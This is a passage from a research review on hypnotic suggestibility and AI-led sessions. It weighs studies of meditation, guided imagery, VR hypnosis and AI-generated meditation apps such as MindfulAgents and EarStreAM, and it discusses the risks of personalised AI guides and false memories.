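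Lush, Naish and Dienes tested one part of this explanation. Participants watched a fast clock hand, lifted a finger whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they first felt the intention to move. On average, 15 meditators placed the intention 66 milliseconds before the movement, 21 people of medium suggestibility placed it 5 milliseconds after, and seven highly suggestible people placed it 119 milliseconds after. The pattern fits the theory, but the highly suggestible group was very small, and Dienes and colleagues acknowledge that the meditators may have learnt from their tradition when an intention is supposed to appear. People also report earlier intentions if they have judged the time of the movement too, so they may partly infer when the intention occurred rather than observe it.

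Dienes and Hutton found further support for this when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt a frontal area that may support awareness of one's own mental states. Responses to four suggestions were about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than after pulses to a control site.

There are also reasons to expect the reverse from a guided session. A beginner practises following a voice at least as much as observing intentions. Relaxation adds little to a hypnotic induction, but encouraging people to be receptive and less critical raises suggestibility, and many meditation guides encourage something similar. Listeners may also come to trust the guide. If their breathing slows when the guide says it will, the suggestion seems to have worked, and in the experiment with secretly altered lighting, apparent success made people more responsive to later suggestions. Researchers would learn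 little about these effects by studying people who have meditated in silence for years.

The fairest test is to assign people to meditation at random and measure their suggestibility before and after. Zoltan Dienes and Peter Lush did this in *Effects of a short-term mindfulness intervention on hypnotisability and mental health*. One group practised awareness of their own mental states, another practised awareness of the outside world, and a third stayed on a waiting list. Relative to the control condition, response to hypnotic suggestions fell by 0.18 of a rating point in the first group, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about a fifth of a point.

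The experiment was inconclusive because the effect they forecast was too small for it to detect. The training raised scores for acting with awareness by 0.35 of a point compared with the waiting list. In a separate sample, each extra point on that measure was associated with a 0.13-point lower response to suggestion. Multiplying the two gives an expected fall of only 0.05 of a point, and they estimate that detecting it would take about 3,000 participants. If that forecast is right, a short mindfulness course gives people practically no protection against suggestion, even if cold control theory is true.

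*Direct comparisons between hypnosis and meditation* (Penazzi and De Pisapia, 2022) describes an older experiment by Heide and co-workers, which also found that brief meditation training did not change hypnotic responsiveness. But after a week of meditation, anxiety fell most in the highly suggestible participants. This is some evidence that suggestible people benefit more from meditation, which might make them more likely to keep using a meditation product. Both training experiments tested whether a course changes a fairly stable trait, not how a listener would respond to a guide's next suggestion after twenty soothing minutes, which matters more for an AI-led session.

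### Guided imagery

Guided imagery is harder to separate from suggestion than meditation is, because many items on suggestibility scales ask people to imagine something. Comparisons of suggestions given with and without a hypnotic induction are therefore also evidence about imagery. A listener who is asked only to imagine a heavy arm will give most of the response they would give under hypnosis.

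This doesn't mean that imagery raises suggestibility, since the listener already had that capacity before the session. To show that it does, researchers would need to find that imagining a guided walk along a beach makes people respond more strongly to a separate suggestion afterwards. The closest evidence is the modest rise in Gandhi and Oakley's "relaxation" group, but that group had already practised the suggestions and had heard a hypnotic induction labelled as relaxation, so an ordinary beach scene might have a smaller effect.

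Wording can turn imagery into suggestion partway through a session. Dienes and colleagues find examples in Tantric Buddhism, where practitioners visualise channels of energy in the body. Practitioners first imagine the channels, but later instructions describe them as something to look at. One teacher promises that students will eventually know where everything is, as they know the contents of a purse. In another exercise, practitioners are meant to be convinced that they are a deity, not merely pretend to be one. Dienes and colleagues compare this with a hypnotic suggestion to become a different person.

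A guide might ask listeners to picture a warm light, then a minute later tell them to notice how it is healing them. The first instruction leaves listeners aware that they are making the image up, but the second invites them to experience it as real. An AI system that composes its script as it goes could drift from the first kind of instruction to the second without anyone deciding it should, so a reviewer would have to read whole sessions, not just their openings.

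### Presence and embodiment

Researchers use the terms presence and embodiment to describe the effects of virtual reality. *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* (Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler, 2022) defines presence as the sense of "being there" in an environment. Embodiment is the sense of owning a body, being located in it and controlling what it does. A headset can make people feel this way about a computer-generated body by showing it move when they move.

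Presence and embodiment in virtual reality may depend partly on what people think is supposed to happen. Forster and colleagues had 44 people in headsets kick soap bubbles with virtual feet. In some rounds the virtual body copied their movements at once, in others it lagged by a third of a second, and in others it was invisible. Another 111 people only watched videos of the task and guessed how they would have felt. Both groups' ratings varied between rounds in similar ways. People in the headsets may therefore have been reporting, or even producing, the experience they thought the experiment called for. Suggestibility also affected the embodiment ratings. The review *Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder* cites an association between response to verbal suggestions and presence, and calls it plausible that highly suggestible people become immersed more easily.

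The longest argument about suggestibility and embodiment concerns the rubber hand illusion, which is much simpler than virtual reality and needs no headset. An experimenter hides the participant's real hand, puts a fake one in view and strokes both with brushes. When the brushes move in time, many people feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some feel that the hand is theirs. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, tested 353 people and found that more suggestible participants reported a stronger illusion. Suggestibility accounted for 9% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of 0.3. It also accounted for 7 to 8% of the variation in how much pain another 404 people felt while watching videos of apparently painful events.

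Lush and colleagues propose that people unknowingly create the experience a task seems to demand, using the same ability they use to respond to a hypnotist. They tried to test this directly by telling some participants to expect the illusion when the brushes were out of step. But the instructions didn't clearly change what participants expected, so the remaining evidence was correlational.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. They found that suggestibility also accounted for 9% of the variation in ratings when the brushes were out of step, which should produce little or no illusion. Once they subtracted those ratings from the ratings for matching strokes, the link with suggestibility disappeared, and the data were 5.7 times more probable if no link existed than if one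 did. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants felt the illusion. Ehrsson and colleagues also cite experiments in which the illusion faded as the delay between the seen and felt strokes grew, and vanished beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. Such a precise limit fits the way neurons combine sight and touch, and it is hard to see why people's expectations would follow it.

In their reply to this criticism, Lush and Seth (2022) argue that the subtraction isn't a fair test. People expect matching strokes to have a stronger effect, whether or not they are suggestible. Highly suggestible people could meet that expectation by having the experience, and less suggestible people by giving the answer that seems to be wanted, so the difference between conditions would look the same in both groups. Lush and Seth add that only people in the top 31% for suggestibility could be expected to agree, even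 mildly, that the rubber hand felt like their own. But *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* notes that the average participant scored only 1.6 out of 5 for suggestibility, and argues that such people are unlikely to produce vivid hallucinations.

Ehrsson and colleagues have the better explanation of why matching strokes matter, because the alternative relies on less suggestible people adjusting their answers by just the right amount. But a company that makes headset sessions doesn't need to know who is right, because both sides accept that suggestible people reported stranger experiences whether or not the strokes matched. Ehrsson and colleagues do think some of this could be a tendency to agree with questionnaires. A virtual body or place will probably affect suggestible users more than others. None of these experiments tested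 whether wearing a headset makes a person more suggestible than they were before.

### Hypnosis delivered in a headset

Trials of hypnosis in virtual reality have mostly measured pain and anxiety. In *Virtual reality hypnosis diminishes experimental cold pain and alters autonomic responses*, 41 healthy volunteers felt painful cold with and without a 20-minute headset session. With the session, their ratings fell from 3.66 to 2.46 out of 10 for worst pain and from 3.68 to 2.21 for unpleasantness. However, the comparison was with no session, so an absorbing film without suggestions might have worked as well. A 2010 trial by Patterson and co-workers addressed this problem by including a group that received virtual reality alone. According to *Sensory stimulations potentializing digital therapeutics pain control*, injured hospital patients who received hypnosis through virtual reality reported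 less pain for up to eight hours than patients who received virtual reality alone or standard care.

Safy, Rousseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual reality hypnosis prior to radiofrequency thermocoagulation for patients with chronic pain*, found no benefit. Their patients in Liège were waiting for doctors to deaden nerves in the spine with heat. One group wore a headset that showed a 17-minute animated boat ride through a wood while a recorded male voice gave an induction and suggestions of comfort and safety. The control group lay down and rested for the same time. Anxiety fell from 4.0 to 2.8 out of 10 in the headset group and from 3.1 to 2.3 in the control group. Pain fell from 6.2 to 3.7 in the headset group and from 5.0 to 3.7 in the control group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

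The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Safy and colleagues had planned for 19 patients in each group, but analysed 18 with the headset and 15 without it. They had added four of those 15 without randomising them. The patients weren't very anxious to begin with, so they had little room to improve. One more patient dropped out after the headset caused cybersickness, a form of motion sickness.

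In an editorial, *Clinical hypnosis*, Hansen, Peter and Wolf (2024) suggest that the weak result may reflect the importance of personal contact in hypnosis. That is possible, but the trial's data can't support it because no group had a live hypnotist. Safy and colleagues think a caregiver's presence throughout may have calmed both groups, which would have hidden any effect of the headset.

Even a successful trial of this kind would provide little evidence about suggestibility. *Effects of Virtual Reality Hypnosis on Pain and Anxiety in Oncology Patients* explains that virtual reality relieves pain mainly by occupying attention, whereas hypnosis is also meant to change what patients expect and how they interpret a sensation. A patient who forgets a needle while watching a passing firefly has been distracted, and may be no more willing than before to accept the next thing the voice says.

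Some researchers nevertheless believe that a headset can help people who respond poorly to ordinary hypnosis. The reasoning, given in *Application of Virtual Reality Technology in Clinical Practice, Teaching, and Research*, is that people have to rely less on their own imagination when the headset provides the sights and sounds. If this is right, a company could no longer assume that a session would have little effect on users with low suggestibility scores.

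The evidence is ambiguous. The experiment on cold pain found a correlation of −0.45 between suggestibility and "the decrease" in pain. Taken literally, this means that less suggestible people got more relief. But if the researchers recorded a fall in pain as a negative number, it means that highly suggestible people got more relief, as they usually do with ordinary hypnosis.

### Immersion and persuasion

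An immersive session might also make people easier to persuade about something unrelated, such as a purchase. *Believing Is Seeing* tested a necessary first step, whether a headset makes the same material more absorbing. Participants used either a headset or the standard format for an anxiety course that trains people to interpret ambiguous situations as less threatening. The headset group reported more emotional involvement and much more presence, with an average presence rating of 4.97, compared with 3.33 in the standard group (*d* = 1.47).

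That is a large difference, but people can feel present in a scene without believing what a voice says there. The course also set out to change how participants interpreted events, so a test of persuasion would need an unrelated argument. It would also need to compare a headset session with the same session on a flat screen. The result could go either way, since people who are looking around may take in less of what they hear. Until a company has run such a test, it has no basis for telling advertisers or regulators that immersion makes its users more or less persuadable.

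### Psychedelic drugs and sleep onset

Psychedelic drugs can alter perception as strikingly as hypnotic suggestions do, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that suggestible people may respond more strongly to the drugs. The drugs may also raise suggestibility, though results vary. Hypnosis and Suggestion lists experiments in which scores on a Stanford scale rose by about 13% after mescaline, about 12% after a combination of drugs, and less than 1% after psilocybin. Nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which isn't a classic psychedelic, raised scores on another Stanford scale by 10% without a hypnotic induction. Because the experiments used different scales, the percentages can't be used to rank the drugs. It is also unclear whether the drugs act on suggestibility directly or whether people who feel woozy expect odd things to happen.

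Sleep onset is relevant to far more users, because people play relaxation recordings in bed. Experiments on people who were awake give conflicting hints about how drowsiness might affect suggestibility. Alcohol makes people less aware that their minds have wandered, and Semmens-Wheeler and co-workers found that it also raised the subjective response to suggestions by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with a placebo drink. If drowsiness reduces self-awareness in the same way, suggestions should work better as people are falling asleep.

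But responding to suggestions also seems to take mental effort. Scott, Williamson and Dienes found that people's response to suggestions fell by about half a point after a difficult task had tired them. Sleepiness probably reduces both self-awareness and the ability to make an effort, so its net effect on suggestibility is hard to predict. Having a few drinks before bed is a clearer concern, because the alcohol experiment measured the effect of drinking directly.

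### The best evidence for each practice

| Practice | Best study | Sample | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term meditation | Semmens-Wheeler's comparison, described by Dienes and colleagues | 12 experts and over 500 others | 3 suggestions passed out of 12, against 5.5 | Moderate that experts respond less; low that meditation is the cause |
| Short meditation course | *Effects of a short-term mindfulness intervention on hypnotisability and mental health* | Randomised; roughly 60 people in the analysis | Response 0.18 of a point lower, within chance | Low in either direction |
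| Guided imagery | Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues' test of suggestions without an induction | 136 students | 1.20 suggestions passed out of 7, against 1.73 with an induction | Fairly high that suggestions work without an induction; low that imagery raises later response |
| Embodiment illusions | Lush and colleagues | 353 people | Suggestibility accounts for 9% of variation in ratings | Moderate that suggestible people report more; disputed why |
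| Hypnosis in a headset | Safy and colleagues, for anxiety | 33 patients | No significant benefit over rest | Low; suggestibility not measured |
| Psychedelic drugs | Experiments listed by Hypnosis and Suggestion | Sizes not listed | Scores up about 13% with mescaline, under 1% with psilocybin | Low |
| Sleep onset | Alcohol and tiring-task experiments, described by Dienes and colleagues | People who were awake | Up 0.8 of a point with alcohol; down about 0.5 after a tiring task | Very low; indirect evidence only |

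## How AI systems run a session and whether suggestion works without a human

The headset sessions in those trials followed fixed scripts. An AI system can instead generate the words for a single listener and session, and can sometimes change the session partway through. The three main designs differ in how much the software controls. In the first, it only chooses a stored recording. In the second, it uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text) to write a script, then reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. In the third, called a closed loop, it changes the session in response to the listener's speech or bodily responses.

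Developers have tested these designs on meditation, not hypnosis, and measured things like mood and engagement rather than suggestibility. The evidence on whether suggestion works without a human guide comes mainly from recordings that people made. Some experiments on people's beliefs about AI are also relevant, though none involved hypnosis.

### Recordings chosen by software

In the simplest design, a company keeps a library of finished recordings. The user picks a goal, such as sleep or stress relief, and the software matches it to a track. *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial meditation apps mostly use language models for this matching, citing Headspace and Balance as examples. It calls these recommenders opaque, because outsiders can't see how the software chooses.

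The safety advantage of this design is that someone can listen to every recording before any user does. The AI can still pick a poorly matched recording, but it can't say anything new. A product sold as "AI hypnosis" could use this design or either of the others, and a customer couldn't tell which from the name alone.

Meditation apps have a commercial problem keeping their listeners. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 26 apps in which about 95% of active users stopped using them within a month. Developers hope that sessions written for each user will hold their attention longer.

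### Scripts written for one listener

Wu and colleagues' system, MindfulAgents, writes such sessions. Before anyone used the app, the developers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model further on definitions and lesson scripts from an existing meditation course, Unified Mindfulness. The model drafted scripts for various goals and lengths, and meditation experts edited some of them. The developers then trained the model to write scripts more like the edited versions than its own drafts. Finally, the experts approved a set of templates, which went into a database.

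A user starts a session by entering a mood, a goal, a technique, a length of 5, 10 or 15 minutes and a preferred amount of guidance. The user can then chat with a second model about how they feel, how earlier sessions went or what a meditation term means. The developers trained this model on more than 30 hours of dialogue between teachers and students. A third model takes an approved template that fits the goal, length and amount of guidance, and rewrites it using the mood, the technique, the chat and summaries of the three most closely related past sessions. A synthetic voice from the company ElevenLabs reads the result aloud.

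The experts approve only the template, and nobody reads the rewritten script before the user hears it. Automatic checks catch errors in the format and the ending, and the developers added prompts and fallback replies to deal with signs of a crisis.

Wu and colleagues tested which inputs improved the scripts by asking two experts to rate sessions written for twelve invented users, without telling them which version of the system had produced each one. The extra training raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.76 out of 10. In the next comparison, a reminder of how the chosen technique works raised it from 6.73 to 7.91. Adding the chat and the related past sessions then raised it from 7.89 to 8.51. The same trained model scored 7.76 in the first comparison but 6.73 in the second, either because the newly generated scripts were worse or because the experts rated them lower when comparing them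 with better ones. The average rating of one batch therefore does not reliably predict the quality of the next.

In a laboratory test, 13 people tried three versions of the system. Eleven of them ranked the version with unmodified templates last. Ratings did not differ significantly between the personalised versions with and without the chat.

The main trial lasted four weeks and had 62 participants. Everyone took the same lessons for two weeks, then practised as often as they liked with either the full system or the unmodified templates. The group with the full system averaged 0.94 sessions a day, compared with 0.40 in the other group. The gap seems smaller when calculated from the session totals. The 29 people with the full system completed 425 sessions and the 33 others completed 279, or about 1.05 and 0.60 per person a day if everyone had the full two weeks. Mindfulness scores rose more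 with the full system, but changes in mood, anxiety and sleep did not differ significantly between the groups.

These results come from fairly diligent people, because the researchers excluded 24 participants who had finished fewer than 11 of the 14 lessons. The trial also doesn't compare an AI with a human teacher, because a model drafted the templates too. Nor can it separate the effect of personalisation from that of novelty. One participant complained that choosing the same focus in the template version produced the same text "over and over again". Still, the trial is reasonable evidence that people use a meditation app more when it writes them a new session each time.

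Personalisation doesn't guarantee a better session. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system that also wrote sessions for individual users, which Nguyen and co-workers built on the Llama 2 model. People rated its sessions no better than those made without AI, largely because the model often made things up.

*Generative Multi-Sensory Meditation* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MindfulVerse, a system that extends generated meditation scripts to virtual reality. Users say what state of mind they want, and the software transcribes the request and reduces it to a guiding keyword. A language model trained on 20,000 meditation questions and answers writes a script from the keyword, and a further step refines it. Other AI tools then generate music and a 360-degree scene to match the spoken guidance. The session is personalized, but the system doesn't yet use signals about the user's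 state to adjust it.

Thirty people tried four kinds of generated session: music, spoken guidance, scenery, and all three combined. Negative feelings fell after all four. The combined session gave the strongest sense of presence on most measures and got the best overall ratings. Optical brain scans showed more activity at the front of the brain during the combined session than at rest.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that generative meditation improves brain activity related to self-regulation, which goes well beyond their data. The resting measurement came from people sitting with their eyes closed and no headset on, and the experiment included no session made by a human. Anything interesting to look at and listen to in a headset might have produced the same changes. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people prefer generated speech, music and scenery together to any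 one of them alone.

### Sessions that respond to the body

A closed loop measures something about the listener, changes the session and then measures again. It can use what the listener says or chooses. MindfulAgents does this in a small way, as its 10- and 15-minute templates include one point where the user interacts with the session. A closed loop can also use sensors, which don't require the listener to do anything.

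*EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app and earphones for office workers. A light sensor in the ear detects the pulse, from which the app calculates heart rate and heart rate variability, the small differences in timing between beats, which tend to shrink under stress. For the first five minutes, the app estimates the wearer's normal values, weighting the wearer's own measurements at 70% and typical values for people of the same age, gender and fitness at 30%.

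The app then checks for stress every three seconds. By default, it looks for both a heart rate at least 10% above baseline and heart rate variability at least 10% below baseline. It uses motion sensors to avoid counting physical activity, such as a walk upstairs, as anxiety. If the stress persists, the app has a language model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, write about 280 words of meditation in the user's preferred style, and a synthetic voice reads them out. After each passage, the app checks the heart rate again. It requests another passage if the rate is still high and stops once it has returned to baseline.

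The app's baseline formula could keep some people in a session too long. Suppose someone's heart normally beats 75 times a minute, but the typical figure for similar people is 65. The baseline would be 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 65 = 72. Once started, a session would continue until the person's heart rate fell below its normal level, unless they turned it off.

Hummel and colleagues wrote their paper to accompany a live demonstration and reported no user study. Visitors could trigger a session by putting a hand in cold water and doing timed mental arithmetic. Even if a trial found a lower heart rate after every session, it would prove little without a comparison group, because a stressed person's heart also slows after a few minutes of sitting quietly.

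A system with a live pulse reading could tell listeners that their heart is slowing when the sensor shows that it already is. Listeners may still credit the guide, which could strengthen later suggestions, as in the experiment with secretly altered lighting, but the system wouldn't need to fake anything. One of Jiang and colleagues' participants wanted something similar, and said of seeing the narrative match their own heart rhythm, "I would trust the system more". EarStreAM's passages probably last two or three minutes each, which is too long for precise timing, and nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of feedback raises suggestibility. Even so, it is the most plausible way for a closed loop to make suggestions stronger than a recording can.

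### Whether suggestion needs a person

People clearly respond to suggestions without a live hypnotist, as they do with the Harvard tape. Recordings are also common in treatment. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* covers 106 studies. In 33, a practitioner delivered the hypnosis in person, and in another 31, a therapist did so and patients also practised alone. Thirteen mainly taught self-hypnosis, 22 used audio recordings and seven used virtual reality. These categories cover all 106 studies, and none of them is an AI guide.

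It is less clear how much a human adds. Palfi, Moga and colleagues (2019), in *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?*, tested University of Sussex psychology students who had already taken a suggestibility test in a group. Of these students, 26 took the second test in a small laboratory room with an experimenter present, and 45 took it alone at home. Everyone heard the same 28-minute recording of an induction and suggestions.

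The laboratory group scored an average of 3.44 out of 10 and the home group 3.13, a difference of 0.31 (95% interval −0.59 to 1.22). Students at home also reported slightly less hypnotic depth. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Scores from the first and second tests correlated at least as strongly for students who took the second test at home (0.74) as for those who took it in the laboratory (0.62).

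Palfi and colleagues call the difference in scores negligible, which is right for their purpose of finding highly suggestible volunteers cheaply. But the interval is too wide to judge what a human presence adds. It includes both a slight improvement when people are alone and a loss nearly as large as the 1.46 points that Martin and Dienes attribute to an induction. Palfi and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 students to the two settings, but only 73 took part. Those who travelled to the laboratory may have been keener on hypnosis, which would have raised that group's scores.

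The experiment also tested only the effect of an experimenter's presence, not of a live voice. Palfi and colleagues cite three comparisons of recorded and live suggestions, by Barber and Calverley (1964), Fassler, Lynn and Knox (2008), and Lush and co-workers, in which scores were similar. But they also cite work by Gfeller, Lynn and Pribble (1987) as evidence that an experimenter can increase responses by building rapport, a feeling of trust and ease between two people. A chatbot might build rapport by replying to the listener, which a recording can't do, and some users of MindfulAgents described its chat as a companion. Studies of recordings may therefore underestimate how strongly people would respond to an AI guide.

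There is good evidence that recorded hypnosis can help patients, but less evidence about how much of the benefit comes from the hypnotic content. In *Self-Administered Hypnosis vs Sham Hypnosis for Hot Flashes*, Elkins, Arring and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 postmenopausal women to one of two sets of recordings. One set contained a relaxing induction and images of coolness, in 20-minute sessions to play daily for six weeks. The other contained white noise labelled "hypnosis". The researchers used the women's diaries to calculate a score combining the frequency and severity of their hot flashes.

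| Outcome | Hypnosis | White noise labelled "hypnosis" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hot flash score by week 6 | 53.4% | 40.9% |
| Fall in hot flash score by week 12 | 60.9% | 44.2% |
| Fall in interference with daily life by week 6 | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Women who felt they had benefited | 90.3% | 64.3% |
| Score at least halved by week 12, among those with data | 60.4% | 42.2% |

By week 6, women who listened to white noise had improved about three-quarters as much as those who listened to hypnosis. Expectancy can't explain all of that improvement, since hot flashes vary and people tend to join trials when their symptoms are bad. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't separate these causes. But the result is consistent with Kekecs and colleagues' finding that white noise works surprisingly well when people believe it is hypnosis.

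Real hypnosis probably worked better than the sham, but the main statistical test, which compared the two groups' scores over all three measurements, narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06). The difference was clearer in the 62 women with a history of breast cancer, whose scores fell by 64% with hypnosis and 36% with white noise. Results at week 12 also depend on who was still taking part, since data were missing for 20 women in the hypnosis group and 41 in the sham group. Elkins and colleagues recorded 15 mild adverse events among nine women and judged that the intervention caused none of them.

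The women also had some human contact, as they met a research assistant twice and staff telephoned them every week during treatment. Those calls may have encouraged them to keep listening, and an app used without staff would lack that support. The trial also had no therapist-led group for comparison. *Clinical Hypnosis and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hot Flashes* describes a 2008 trial in which five weekly 50-minute sessions with personalised suggestions cut scores by 68%. The recordings in the later trial cut scores by 53.4%, but the two trials took place more than a decade apart with different women, so the difference is only weak evidence that a therapist helps.

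An AI can do at least some of a human guide's work in a related kind of treatment. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), a text chatbot replaced the trained person who normally guides people through a mental task meant to reduce unwanted memories. All 100 participants successfully completed several conversations with it. Two people graded the chatbot's explanations using criteria from the training of human staff, and an AI grader's scores agreed closely with theirs. However, the chatbot's job was to explain a procedure clearly, while a hypnotic suggestion also has to make something seem to happen by itself.

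### What people expect of an AI

No published experiment appears to have measured hypnotic suggestibility under an AI guide, or to have given people the same suggestions while telling some that the guide is human and others that it is an AI. The nearest evidence concerns placebo effects (benefits from expecting a treatment to work) and nocebo effects (harms from expecting something bad).

Believing that an AI is helping can change how people judge their own performance, and perhaps how well they perform. For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told people that an AI would study their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them. This raised people's expectations and their ratings of how well they had done, but did not significantly change how many errors they made. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people performed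 better and responded faster when they wrongly believed an AI was assisting them, even when researchers had told them the AI would make them perform worse. A modest description or a warning on an app may therefore not cancel the expectations that the word "AI" creates.

The word "personalised" may have a stronger effect. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* includes a feasibility study with a fake pain-relief machine. People who thought the machine had been adjusted for them reported a 38% reduction in pain, compared with 19% in the control group. Only 17 people took part, so the true difference could be much smaller. The study is still some evidence that calling an AI session personalised would strengthen its effect even if everyone got the same script, and companies that sell these sessions will almost certainly advertise them that way.

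Human-like characters on a screen have had mixed results. In *A virtual experimenter does not increase placebo hypoalgesia* (2020), a computer-controlled character gave people interactive instructions between two rounds of painful heat to change their expectations. This didn't increase placebo pain relief among the 54 participants. In *Context-Dependent Placebo Hypoalgesia Through Observational Learning*, 47 people watched either a human or an avatar receive a painful stimulus with and without a placebo, and then felt less pain with the placebo themselves. According to a University of Maryland account of what seems to be the same experiment, avatars worked better than humans in immersive virtual reality, while humans worked better on an ordinary screen. The avatars were fellow patients rather than guides, but the result suggests an artificial guide could be more convincing in a headset than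 on a phone.

The wording of a session could matter too. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that AI-written text could strengthen both placebo and nocebo effects. The text is fluent, sounds confident and often expresses empathy, which may lead patients to expect good results. But it also contains errors that sound authoritative, and patients who notice them, or worry about them, may become anxious. Blease notes that direct evidence is lacking.

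Blease describes an experiment in which messages written by an AI made people feel more understood than messages written by humans, but the effect weakened when people learned who or what had written them. When the researchers labelled both kinds honestly, people rated them about equally. So telling listeners that their guide is an AI might reduce its influence somewhat, but is unlikely to remove it.

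The label will also mean different things to different people. In a 2024 American survey that Blease cites, 51% of Black adults and 44% of Hispanic adults trusted health advice from AI, compared with 29% of white adults. If trust raises expectancy, the same session could influence some groups more than others. Attitudes have probably shifted since then, because far more people now use AI.

Researchers could easily test this by giving everyone the same suggestions in the same voice, telling half of them that the guide is human and half that it is an AI, and comparing their scores. Going by the spread of scores in Palfi and colleagues' data, they would need a little over 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point out of 10. Since people can take the test at home, a company with an AI hypnosis product could run the study in a few weeks.

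### The concerns of hypnosis professionals

For *Biodigital hypnotherapists and AI therapy*, Jauffret and Abreu (2025) asked 20 early- and mid-career hypnosis professionals what they expected from hypnosis led by avatars, AI and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of a person). Eighteen were concerned about increased suggestibility. Fifteen warned of psychological decompensation, in which a person who has been coping stops being able to. All 20 said that automated systems can't adapt to a patient's emotional state.

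Jauffret and Abreu say these answers underscore "critical dangers", but the interviews recorded opinions and did not measure harm. Agreement among twenty people is weak evidence about a technology that few hypnotists can have had much chance to observe. The hypnotists also have a stake in the answer, since Jauffret and Abreu suggest that such systems could replace human hypnotherapists within a decade.

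The point on which all 20 practitioners agreed is the most doubtful, because some AI systems do adapt to the user. MindfulAgents changes its script according to the user's reported mood, and EarStreAM reacts to the user's heart rate. The claim that these systems adapt poorly would be easier to defend. A therapist can see that a client has started to cry, whereas EarStreAM would detect only that the heart rate had not yet come down, and would play another passage. The warning about decompensation deserves attention because therapists see how clients react to hypnosis. It gives researchers something to test for, but it is not evidence of how often decompensation happens.

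### What an AI guide adds to a recording

Recorded suggestions can already work on someone alone at home, so the additional risk from an AI guide comes from what it can do that a recording can't.

An AI-led session can use personal information. A listener to a recording reveals almost nothing, but MindfulAgents invites people to describe what is troubling them just before a session begins. The system stores these conversations and the scripts in a database on a commercial service, and relies on other companies' software to write and speak the session. With EarStreAM, it isn't clear what data leaves the phone. Hummel and colleagues write in one place that requests to the language model include current body measurements, and in another that they exclude personal and physiological information. The demonstration may have worked differently from the full design, but a user would have no way of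 telling what was sent.

Personal information also lets an AI system tailor suggestions to the listener. A recording about confidence has to suit everyone, while a generated script can mention the listener's interview on Thursday. Users of MindfulAgents often liked this personalization and said it made them feel understood. In a hypnosis session, it could make suggestions more effective, whether they are helpful, careless or designed to serve someone else's interests.

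A system that stores every session can return to a theme for months. Human therapists do this too, but they have training and professional duties. At present the results can be clumsy, and several users complained that MindfulAgents kept bringing up the same event. It would be more serious if the model summarised a session wrongly, because the mistake would then shape later sessions.

Live adaptation makes sessions harder to review. A reviewer can check a recording by listening to it once, but an adaptive app generates a different session each time. The 29 people who used the full version of MindfulAgents generated 425 sessions in about two weeks. If those sessions averaged ten minutes, listening to them all would take about 71 hours. A million people using such an app at the same rate would generate roughly a million sessions a day, so reviewers could check only a small sample. A company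 that wanted to be sure of what its users heard would have to limit what the model could say, as Wu and colleagues tried to do with their templates.

A fixed script also preserves the precautions its developers took. Palfi and colleagues used a revised version of an older scale. The developers of the revision left out two suggestions, to have a dream and to go back to childhood, because such personal material can bring up distressing memories. A language model asked for a session about self-esteem could easily include a return to childhood, since the idea is common in popular writing about hypnosis.

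Finally, the operator can change an AI guide without anyone noticing. It may rewrite the model's instructions, alter the templates or switch models, and the supplier may update the model. Any of these changes affects every later session, possibly for every user at once. A suspicious listener could compare an old recording with a new one, but generated sessions always differ, so a user who started hearing gentle encouragement to upgrade their subscription would have difficulty showing that anything had changed. Chatbots can already persuade people in ordinary conversation, and they may meet less resistance from listeners who have closed their eyes and agreed to follow their guidance.

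## False memories from suggestive sessions

A guided session can leave a person remembering something that never happened, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The guide invites the listener to picture an event in detail, and weeks later the listener can recall the image without remembering that it came from the session. Researchers have studied this mainly with human interviewers, hypnotists and recordings. The experiments with AI used ordinary conversations, with no hypnotic induction, meditation or guided imagery.

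### How an imagined event becomes a memory

People have to infer whether a memory comes from a real event or from their imagination. *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation* (Wilson, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) describes two clues they use. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, and imagining something usually leaves some record of the mental work it took.

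People tell real memories from imagined ones partly by their sensory detail and partly by whether they remember the mental effort of imagining. A session can weaken both clues. If the guide asks about colours, sounds and smells, the imagined event gains sensory detail. If the image seems to arrive by itself, as it does when a suggestion works, the listener has little effort to remember. In *Hypnosis and memory*, Mazzoni, Laurence and Heap think this feeling of involuntariness may be one reason why false memories from hypnosis feel much like real ones.

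An AI guide's reactions can make a listener more confident in a false memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) cites experiments in which an interviewer's approval strengthened witnesses' false memories of things they had made up. It also cites experiments in which people who heard a false suggestion repeatedly were more likely to remember having witnessed it. An AI guide that encourages the listener and brings up the same theme in later sessions would supply both the approval and the repetition.

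### Imagination inflation

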